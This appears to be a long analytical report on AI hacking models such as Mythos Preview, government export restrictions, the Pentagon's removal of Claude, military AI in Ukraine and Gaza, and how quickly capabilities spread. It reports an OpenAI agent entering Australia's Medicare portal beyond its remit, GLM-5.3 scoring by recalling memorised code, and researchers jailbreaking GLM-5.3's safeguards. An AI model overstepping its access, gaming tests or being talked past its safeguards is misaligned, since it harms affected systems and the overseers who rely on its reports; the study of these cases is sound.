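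VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the record a failure and counts only 217 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeated this number for a wider audience. Cornelißen explains that the 217 covers only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed list, whereas the dashboard's 629 includes repairs that maintainers released without answering the report. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, and Cornelißen runs a smaller AI service that searches for them, so neither is disinterested. Even by the higher count, seven out of eight reported flaws have no known patch.

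The dashboard also covers only open-source projects, so it leaves out the repairs that partners make to their own products, which were most of what Glasswing was for. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The Times Leader editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* credits Glasswing with more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but gives no figure for how many the partners repaired.

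Companies may have needed more repair staff rather than a stronger model. In the three weeks after Anthropic began selling Claude Security, a code-checking tool, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. The tool ran on Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. Anthropic attributes the difference from open-source software largely to these companies fixing their own code. The flaws may have been easier or less serious, but the comparison suggests that repairs depended heavily on who had to make them.

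Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, which is shorter than a lead of 23 days. But maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then, and the average leaves out the slowest cases if it covers only finished patches. Users also have to install a patch before it protects them, and according to Times Leader, many organisations normally take 30 to 60 days to deal with critical flaws.

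Adding two weeks for the patch gives a total of 44 to 74 days. If the partners' earlier access lengthened the head start to defenders by three weeks, that head start would also be 44 days. Only the fastest of these organisations would then have finished in time, and most would still have been preparing their defences when attackers were ready. The head start would be longer if criminals could not get past GPT-5.5's safeguards, or if the attack required the better exploits that Mythos could write.

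Hurried repairs carry their own risk. ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’* (2026) describes research by Terra Security, which found that the share of open-source fixes reported as broken within 90 days rose from under 0.5 per cent to 2.3 per cent in a few months, mostly after March. Terra did not directly blame AI for the increase. A patch shows attackers where a flaw was and how the developer tried to fix it, so an incomplete patch can lead them to a gap nearby.

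So far, attackers seem to have used few of the newly reported flaws. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. Times Leader cites a Google report that puts the exploitation rate for all newly disclosed flaws at about 0.2 per cent. The early repairs may have helped, but attackers may also have had easier methods, and victims may not have noticed some attacks. The low numbers are evidence against the predictions of immediate disaster, but they don't prove that Glasswing prevented one.

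Other people were finding the same flaws. VulnCheck counted 2 duplicates in Anthropic's list in September and 1,670 in November. Anthropic updates the list in batches, so many of these may be older cases that it had only just marked. If the duplicates are mostly independent discoveries, a state that hoards flaws can expect to lose them sooner, which adds to the pressure to use them.

### Defenders outside the programme

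Glasswing had about 200 outside members after its June expansion. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In April, the largest American technology companies could search their own systems with Mythos Preview, but a small hospital could not. The hospital could still benefit when Microsoft or Apple fixed products it used, but nobody was checking the unusual software it had written for itself.

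Chinese officials also resented being left out. Anthropic generally answered calls for wider access by saying that, to its knowledge, no company had safeguards strong enough to stop users from using such a model to attack other people's software. Until such safeguards existed, it would add partners gradually, starting with those whose failure would harm the most people. It estimated that a major attack on a typical new partner's code could affect more than 100 million people.

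That answer was easier to defend before a rival put a comparable model on general sale. After April, restricting Mythos still withheld whatever advantage it had left in writing exploits, but others could now buy the general ability to carry out the attacks in AISI's test. Better safeguards would not fully answer the Chinese complaint either, because rules that bind only ordinary customers do not reassure a government that fears what America might do with the model.

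In June Anthropic tried to separate the two problems by offering Mythos 5 to a few vetted organisations and releasing a public version, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that blocked or weakened its help with dangerous tasks. This gave more customers access to the same underlying system, but the public version's safety depended on the safeguards, and the American government intervened within days.

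### What governments did

On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by cutting off every customer, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The firm describes the order as an escalation in America's use of export controls and warns that AI companies may have to check their users' nationality.

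Cybersecurity News (2026), a trade site, reports that Amazon executives and reviewers at the National Security Agency had raised concerns about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. If that account is right, the order was a reaction to deployment, because foreign customers cannot jailbreak a model that stays in the laboratory. The order also came from the developer's own government, which is the side that gains from the lead in most arguments about early deployment.

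The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations a few days before it lifted the remaining restrictions, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted those restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the order. The German broadcaster DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

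The episode is useful evidence about lock-in because Anthropic could withdraw its online models at once and restore them just as easily. But the interruption was a weak test of customers' dependence, since the company had released the models only three days before the order. Cutting off a bank after two years of use would be much more disruptive.

The order may still have a lasting effect on foreign customers, who learned that Washington could cut off their access to an American model overnight. The restrictions lasted less than three weeks, but if they prompted another government to build its own model, that programme could continue for years.

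Britain's response was milder. AISI tested the models and published its results, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on protecting networks, issued guidance on using AI to find flaws. In August, after researchers found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, the US National Security Agency issued a warning about the flaws rather than about a rival's possession of an AI system.

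China's reported response was closer to escalation. Its officials were drafting sanctions that would have hit American AI companies, although drafting sanctions is a smaller step than imposing them.

Commentators expected more than governments are known to have done. A source quoted by Axios in March thought a large-scale attack could come that year. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li predicted that the breakthrough might intensify geopolitical competition. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat Mythos, and the speed of progress in AI hacking, as a national security risk requiring urgent action. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* observed that companies' announcements of such models have fuelled speculation. These forecasts and recommendations are not evidence that a state armed faster because of Glasswing.

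The known reactions were tests, warnings, guidance, export controls and plans for sanctions. None suggests that a rival considered a preventive attack. But governments would keep such a plan secret, as they would most new hacking programmes, so the public record shows trade disputes much more reliably than military preparation. The record also covers only a few months, and a programme that started in April might not produce anything visible for years.

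### Accidents on another government's network

An AI system can end up on a foreign government's network even if no country deployed it against that government. In 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that acts on computers by itself, gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Because Australia is an American ally, its officials had little reason to suspect the start of an attack, and they could raise the matter with OpenAI and the US government.

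The same access would look different between enemies. Suppose an American company's agent accidentally entered a Chinese health database during a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese officials would see commands coming from American computers, perhaps before the company noticed anything wrong. They would have to decide whether they were dealing with a faulty agent, a spy collecting patients' records or the first step of an attack on civilian services. If they misjudged the intrusion, they could retaliate.

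In September, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents. In the imagined case, Washington could use it to tell Beijing that the agent had acted without permission and that the company was shutting it down. Chinese officials would probably find this explanation more convincing if it arrived before they discovered the intrusion, so the channel would be much less useful if the company waited several days to tell its government.

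A message alone would not prove that the intrusion was accidental, since a government caught spying could make the same claim. The company's records of the agent's instructions and actions might support the claim, but they could also reveal how the system works or which other networks the agent had reached. Two governments that expected to use the channel would benefit from agreeing beforehand on what evidence to share.

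## What military adoption shows about dependence

The customers who lost Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 had hardly begun to depend on them. American defence and intelligence agencies, by contrast, had been using the company's Claude models since 2024. When President Trump ordered them to stop in February 2026, the Pentagon took more than seven months to comply. Ukraine, Russia and Israel have also relied on AI in wartime, and in all these cases some parts of the system were much easier to change than others.

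### How the Pentagon came to rely on Claude

Project Maven began in 2017 as a programme to label images from drones. It grew into the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence. The American company Palantir runs the platform. According to a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis, Palantir's technology chief told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling from $480 million to $1.3 billion.

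Language models came later. The BBC reported in October 2026 that Maven's data went to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

Anthropic was the first advanced AI company to have its tools used in classified government work, and until early 2026 Claude was the only model authorised for it, according to Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said the Pentagon's leaders had a "whoa moment" when they realised they had no alternative. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him calling this reliance a mistake even apart from the later dispute, because the only supplier might have fallen behind its competitors.

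Security approvals may have prolonged Anthropic's early lead. Officials vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a top-secret facility clearance, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). A competitor without a clearance could have faced a similar wait, however good its model was.

### Seven months to remove a model

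In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would label it a "supply chain risk" or perhaps invoke a law that treats a company as essential to national security and compels it to supply its products.

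Anthropic refused again. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave heavy users such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's technology from all its systems within 180 days, by 1 September.

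People close to the work disagreed about how hard it would be to replace Claude. A source close to Palantir called swapping one model for another "simple", according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. But Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026) cites a source who said Palantir would have to rebuild the parts of Maven that were built with Claude. Users inside the department told the trade publication Capacity that the replacement could take up to 18 months, because they would have to retrain tools, reconnect them to other software and check again that everything worked.

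On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that Maven had moved "months ago". The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after the order. The BBC's sources said Claude had still been in use the week before, for intelligence gathering and for operations against Iran. They also described Claude as deeply embedded in Maven, so either Maven's move was less complete than Michael suggested or the late use was outside Maven.

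The civilian agencies were much faster. The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of the order, and the Treasury removed it from its systems within a week. Staff who use a model mainly as a chat tool can stop using it overnight, although some of their work may go undone. Replacing Claude in Maven meant changing software that people relied on every day. This fits Kim's finding that programmers had far less to change when a program only sent a model written instructions.

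Still, the seven months reflect more than technical difficulty. The Pentagon was allowed six months, and the United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order, which gave analysts good reason not to change their tools. Anthropic was also challenging the order in court, so a manager might reasonably have waited to see whether the work was necessary. But the department was also under strong political pressure to finish.

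The Pentagon could keep running the existing model without Anthropic's help. Models supplied for military systems were static copies that Anthropic could not alter or shut down, and it could not see what users asked them. The department did need the company for new versions and for permission to use them in new ways, and their dispute was about that permission.

### Thirty days to install a new one

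Hegseth had set a much faster pace in a strategy memo dated 9 January and published by the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department. He told officials to work with suppliers so that the latest models would reach the military within 30 days of public release. The memo also made permission for "any lawful use" a standard term of AI contracts.

Installing a new model takes less work than removing an old one. A team can run the new model beside the old one and move work across gradually. To remove the old model, the team has to find every program that calls it, including those a contractor wrote, and show that each still works with the replacement. The department could therefore meet the 30-day target every time and still have a two-year-old model in use.

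Regular replacement could make the next removal easier, because a team that changes models every month will have up-to-date tests and know which instructions tend to fail. Hegseth also required modular designs that would let an outside company replace a part without the main contractor's help. Maven evidently did not work that way in March, since Palantir had to do the rebuilding.

A 30-day limit also leaves little time for checks. Claude can't be updated piece by piece like ordinary software. Each new version replaces the old one completely, and cloud companies and the department test it before approving it for operations. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and he set up a board that could waive any requirement not fixed by law. Brundage worried that developers would shorten their testing to beat competitors, and in this case the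 customer was asking them to hurry.

A new model may also be of limited use even if it arrives on time. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The department's own AI platform, GenAI.mil, didn't let the official build agents or connect a model to email.

### What outlasted Claude

The Pentagon kept Maven. In March, the month the removal began, it was reportedly making Maven a "program of record", a status that makes it easier for the whole military to adopt, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). The department now uses several companies' models, but it has committed itself further to the platform many of its analysts use to access them.

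Staff were also getting used to working with AI in general. Another official told Vincent that staff could not bring in work unless they had run it through AI at least once. An office with that rule can change suppliers easily enough but would struggle to go back to working without AI.

In April, news reports said that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos, and White House officials discussed working with the company on it. The judge in California could not see why the government would seek such help from a firm it considered an intolerable risk. The BBC's sources said Pentagon employees used Mythos throughout the dispute. Officials had several substitutes for an ordinary language model, but they may have had none for Mythos, because it was well ahead of its rivals at hacking.

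That judge, Rita Lin, had written in March that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude" (The Week, *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*). In August she ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and broken the law. But the Pentagon had also used a second law, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one.

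The two courts applied different laws and did not disagree about Anthropic's motives. The law in Lin's case requires a malicious purpose, but the appeals court held that the law before it does not, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government no longer claimed Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, but the appeals court found it enough that the company trained the models and could in theory supply altered ones. A military that holds its own copy of a model can therefore still worry that the developer will alter the next version.

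*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government opposed Anthropic's request for the full appeals court to reconsider. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026), a narrower claim than the department's statement in October.

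None of these accounts links any Iranian action to the use of Claude. Iran had to respond to an air campaign regardless of which software helped plan it, so the case provides very little evidence about escalation, though it provides a good deal about dependence.

### Drones and jammers in Ukraine

The Pentagon could choose when to change its model, but in Ukraine the enemy often forces the change. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American research institute, told Congress in March 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided American artillery shell, hit its target about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but 6 per cent six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. The shell doesn't use AI, but this is one of the few public measurements of how fast a countermeasure took effect.

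Jamming also cuts the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot. One answer is to have the pilot mark a target on the screen and let software on the drone follow it over the last stretch without the link. In a 2025 CSIS report on Ukraine's autonomous warfare, Kateryna Bondar put the success rate at 10 to 20 per cent for drones under manual control and 70 to 80 per cent for those with autonomous navigation. At the midpoints of those ranges, autonomous navigation reduces the average number of drones used per hit from six or seven to one or two. The rates are estimates from the war, not results of a controlled trial.

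If a drone already carries a camera and a small computer, its maker can send out an improved recognition program as a file, but a drone without the computer needs that part added first. Changing the radio frequency to avoid jamming may also require different equipment, so a fix that sounds like a software update can depend on manufacturing new parts.

Hardware changes took longer to spread. In spring 2024, Russia began using drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands and can't be jammed. Ukrainian companies were testing their own versions that year, but Ukraine did not field them in large numbers until 2025. Manufacturers needed a supply of fibre and frames that could carry the heavy spool, and pilots had to learn to fly without snagging the line.

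Russia also attacked the people who flew Ukraine's drones. Rubikon, a specialised drone organisation that Russia set up in August 2024, trained crews to hunt Ukrainian pilots and the vehicles that supplied them. New software could not protect a pilot whose position the enemy had found, so Ukrainian units had to hide their crews better, move them and supply them more safely. Soldiers have to practise such changes before they work.

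By early 2025 neither the Ukrainian nor the Russian army could easily have given up small drones. In February, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated that these drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. Ukraine had made its drone forces a separate branch of the military. Ukrainian manufacturers could rewrite their own software but still bought many motors, batteries and electronic parts from China, which also supplied Russia. A unit could replace one type of drone within months, but the dependence on Chinese parts was much harder to end.

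Most of this was adaptation. Jammers, optical fibre and netting over roads all reduce a weapon's effect without widening the war. But Rubikon's attacks on supply routes extended intense fighting further behind the front. United Nations monitors also found that short-range drones killed and injured more civilians in January 2025 than any other weapon did. People piloted most of those drones, so these casualties reflect the spread of cheap drones more than the spread of autonomy.

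### Israel's targeting systems

Israel's military uses a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings and other sites for attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that in the Gaza war of 2021 it produced 100 targets a day, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 in a year. If finding targets was what limited the bombing, the number of strikes should have risen sharply that year. Yuval Abraham's *A mass assassination factory*, published by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 in 2023, gives the number of targets struck in five wars, from which the daily rate follows:

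| War in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Targets struck per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

Israel bombed at a slower pace in 2021, when it was using the Gospel, than in 2012. The large rise came in 2023, after Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and the government set out to destroy the group. Israel could hardly have kept up that pace for long without a fast way of finding targets, so the Gospel probably made the campaign possible without causing it.

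In April 2024 Abraham reported in +972, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that a second system, Lavender, had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Early in the war, the officers said, they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. They did this even though the army knew from checking a sample that Lavender was wrong about one time in ten. At that rate, up to about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked.

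The Israeli military denied this account. It called Lavender a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It also said its analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law and Israeli rules.

The military has not published records of how long each review took or what the analyst looked at, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. The officers were anonymous, and their account may describe the worst period or the worst teams. The military's reply describes what its rules require, and busy officers may not have followed them.

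*The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that, within hours of the Hamas attack, Israeli commanders had changed the rules to let officers risk up to 20 civilians in a single strike, including strikes on junior fighters. Officers could have applied that order to a list compiled by hand. But the order and the software would have reinforced each other, because officers allowed to attack junior fighters would want thousands of names, and analysts can't investigate that many people as carefully as they once investigated a few commanders.

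Dependence on brief reviews would be a form of lock-in even if the software were easy to replace. Suppose that a careful review takes two hours and a brief one takes 20 seconds. Twenty analysts working ten hours each could review 100 people a day carefully or 36,000 briefly. Once commanders have planned a campaign around thousands of names, they can restore careful review only by hiring many more analysts or attacking far fewer people.

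The Israeli military replaced a supplier quickly. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from an Israeli military unit after the *Guardian* and its partners reported that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on the company's servers. The *Guardian*'s sources said the unit had already moved the data within days of the first report and planned to use Amazon instead. The unit kept its recordings, so it could continue the surveillance on another company's servers.

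Israel's opponents mostly adapted to Israeli intelligence as a whole, since they couldn't tell which strikes AI had assisted. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, told fighters to stop carrying mobile phones near the front and relied more on pagers. Israel exploited this in September 2024 by detonating pagers it had filled with explosives. Hamas had built its tunnels long before either targeting system existed. The clearest escalation came from Israel, the side that had the systems, when it began bombing at three times the pace of 2021.

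### Why wars cannot isolate the effect of AI

In Gaza, the aims of the war, the limit on civilian deaths and the scale of AI use all changed at about the same time in autumn 2023, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI systems such as Lavender from the effects of the new orders and limits. The Pentagon's removal of Claude likewise coincided with a war and a lawsuit, either of which could have slowed it.

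Armies also don't hand out new equipment at random. Suppose skilled crews hit with 40 per cent of their ordinary drones and less skilled crews with 20 per cent. If commanders give autonomous drones only to the skilled crews, who then hit with 60 per cent, comparing the two groups makes autonomy seem to add 40 percentage points when it added 20. The result would also depend on when the effect was measured, since an enemy who found a countermeasure in six weeks could wipe out a real gain before the measurement was finished.

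A commander could better estimate how the new software affects the drones' hit rate by giving it to a randomly chosen half of a group of similar crews and comparing both halves over the same weeks. Few commanders would want to withhold a promising weapon from the other half during a battle, although a shortage might force them to. Even this comparison could not show whether the two countries would have fought less fiercely if neither had deployed the drones.

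## How fast AI capabilities spread

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Michael Horowitz suggested that military AI would spread quickly if private companies drove progress and armies could use much the same algorithms as civilians. Being first would then bring little lasting advantage. He expected many countries to compete, as they did in steel and chemicals in the late nineteenth century.

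He also described two ways early adopters could keep their advantage for longer. The most important military uses might depend on research that only armed forces do, which rivals would find harder to imitate. Or computing might become so expensive that only the richest countries and companies could afford the best systems.

Hacking is a good test of the first possibility because the ability comes from general models that companies build to sell. A targeting platform such as Maven is closer to the second because much of its value lies in secret data and military procedures. Researchers have measured the spread of models many times since 2025, but nobody has published comparable figures for whole military systems.

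### How researchers measure a lag

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's service. Researchers take a new open model's score and measure how long ago the best closed model was at that level. This gives the lag at one level of ability, but does not show how far ahead the best closed model is now, as yaroslavvb points out in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). In June 2026, for example, one open model scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

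In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found an average lag of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the open model with the highest score on Epoch's index, which combines many tests, and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The best open models scored an average of 8 points below the best closed models, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

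Their rule for catching up was generous. Because the scores are estimates, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When they required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months.

Under the stricter rule, Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind when the Chinese company Moonshot published it on 20 April. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the score of about 153.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released on 18 November. The lag grows daily until somebody publishes a better open model, so without one it would have passed six months by late May.

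Even the stricter figure may be too low. Edwards and Emberson note that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that some private testers run open models through outside companies, which may make them perform below their true ability.

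The lag also varies widely between inventions. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, but the first strong open reasoning model came out four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. A rival government may have models it hasn't published, so the lag of open models is a better guide to what criminals can get than to what China can do. Epoch AI found that Chinese models of all kinds have lagged behind American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

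### Lags in hacking

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave separate figures for hacking. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older.

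The lag was longer on The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its tests of open models from most of 2025. The newer range understates the lag of DeepSeek's model, which did worse on the simulated network than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been the best of its time.

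AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. The simulations also can't show whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

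Neither evaluation could show how soon an open model would match Mythos Preview. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reported that the model could also build complete exploits by itself.

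The tests by Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic included ExploitBench, which uses real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, but a broader measure also shows a fairly short lag. In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index of hacking tests.

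Other methods give similar results. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, estimated a general lag of 4.4 months from the length of task that models can complete (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figures, which differ by almost three months between two models on the same day.

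| Measurement | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | General | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

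The methods differ too much for the table to show whether the lag is growing or shrinking. If the lag is 120 to 210 days (about four to seven months) and an attack takes 10 days to prepare, the leader in the earlier timing model has 130 to 220 days to finish its own defences before it can be attacked. A laggard whose defences take 100 days remains exposed until day 220 to 310, depending on the lag.

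### Why equal scores can hide unequal abilities

A model may do well on a test because it remembers the answer. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had added to open-source programs. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model can then find the flaw by comparing the original code with the altered version, without searching for it. This would not work on software the model has never seen, such as a power company's private code. Irregular had observed the same behaviour in closed models, so memory may raise the scores of both open-weight and closed models, though not necessarily by the same amount.

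New targets avoid this problem but can produce a different ranking. In November the Israeli firm A Security tested models on web applications built for the purpose, with 14 planted flaws in each set. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The best closed model found 86 per cent, a difference of about one flaw in 14. The test included no Anthropic model, and A Security ran every model inside its own system, which may have suited some better than others.

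An attack on a real organisation also requires someone to choose a target, get into its network and avoid its defenders. AISI's simulations do not test these steps, so two countries' models could score equally even if only one country had the staff and intelligence to break into a military network.

But an open model may be more useful to a criminal than its score suggests. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. A weaker model that complies and stays available may be more useful to an attacker than a closed model that refuses to help or whose developer closes the attacker's account.

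### Routes by which a capability spreads

**Independent discovery** can be quick because others learn from a success that the goal is achievable. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that after OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, several laboratories made their own within months, some with several times less computation. OpenAI also soon rivalled Mythos Preview at hacking, which shows that companies working on similar models can develop the same capability separately. Independent discovery still requires experiments, and companies such as Zhipu and MiniMax use much more computation for those than for a model's final training.

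**Publication** reduces the number of experiments a follower needs. A small group of academics nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had made only limited information public. The leader can also adopt improvements that followers publish. Even a follower who understands everything immediately may need about three months to train a new model, while the leader continues to advance.

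Epoch's essay calls distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, the most convincing explanation of how companies with less computing power keep up. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Developers have distilled one DeepSeek model with about 4 billion tokens of text, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch roughly estimates that distillation can reduce the computation needed for broad abilities severalfold, and by more for a narrow capability.

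Figures for DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models distilled from it show why narrow abilities are easier to transfer:

| Model | Parameters in use at once | Mathematics test | Science test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of the mathematical ability, but it did only a little better than guessing on the four-option multiple-choice science test. Nobody has published comparable results for hacking, which needs both reasoning and detailed knowledge of software.

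A developer can slow distillation by withholding its strongest model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If the models it sells refuse to write exploits, their answers will contain few exploits for others to train on. This may be one reason Kimi K3 is weak at hacking, a weakness The Decoder suggests distillation could explain. American companies also want their government to regulate distillation, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026), but a distant customer using false names would be hard to identify.

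**Theft of weights** has the least public evidence of any route. Victims may not know about a theft, and thieves have good reason to keep quiet. The best-known leak is of LLaMA, whose weights Meta had intended for approved researchers. Within weeks of the weights appearing online in March 2023, outsiders produced versions that followed instructions, needed less memory or handled images, according to an essay by Kyle Dotterrer for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The partners in Project Glasswing never received model weights, so they could not leak them this way.

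A developer has some chance of noticing the theft of a model's weights because the files are so large. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. Copying a closed model of that size over a connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 35 hours, and could take much longer if the company limited outgoing data. Slow transfers would not stop an employee who carried the weights out on a disk.

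**Open release** is the fastest route, since anyone with enough storage can download the model the same day. Running it is harder, as Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 AI chips. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below the top score. But hardware delays small users only for a while. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the best models from a year before or less.

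The route also depends on companies continuing to publish. Meta argued for open models in 2024 and later moved towards closed ones, while several Chinese companies opened theirs after DeepSeek's success. If two or three companies changed their policies, the measured lag could grow with no change in what the others know how to build.

### What does not copy easily

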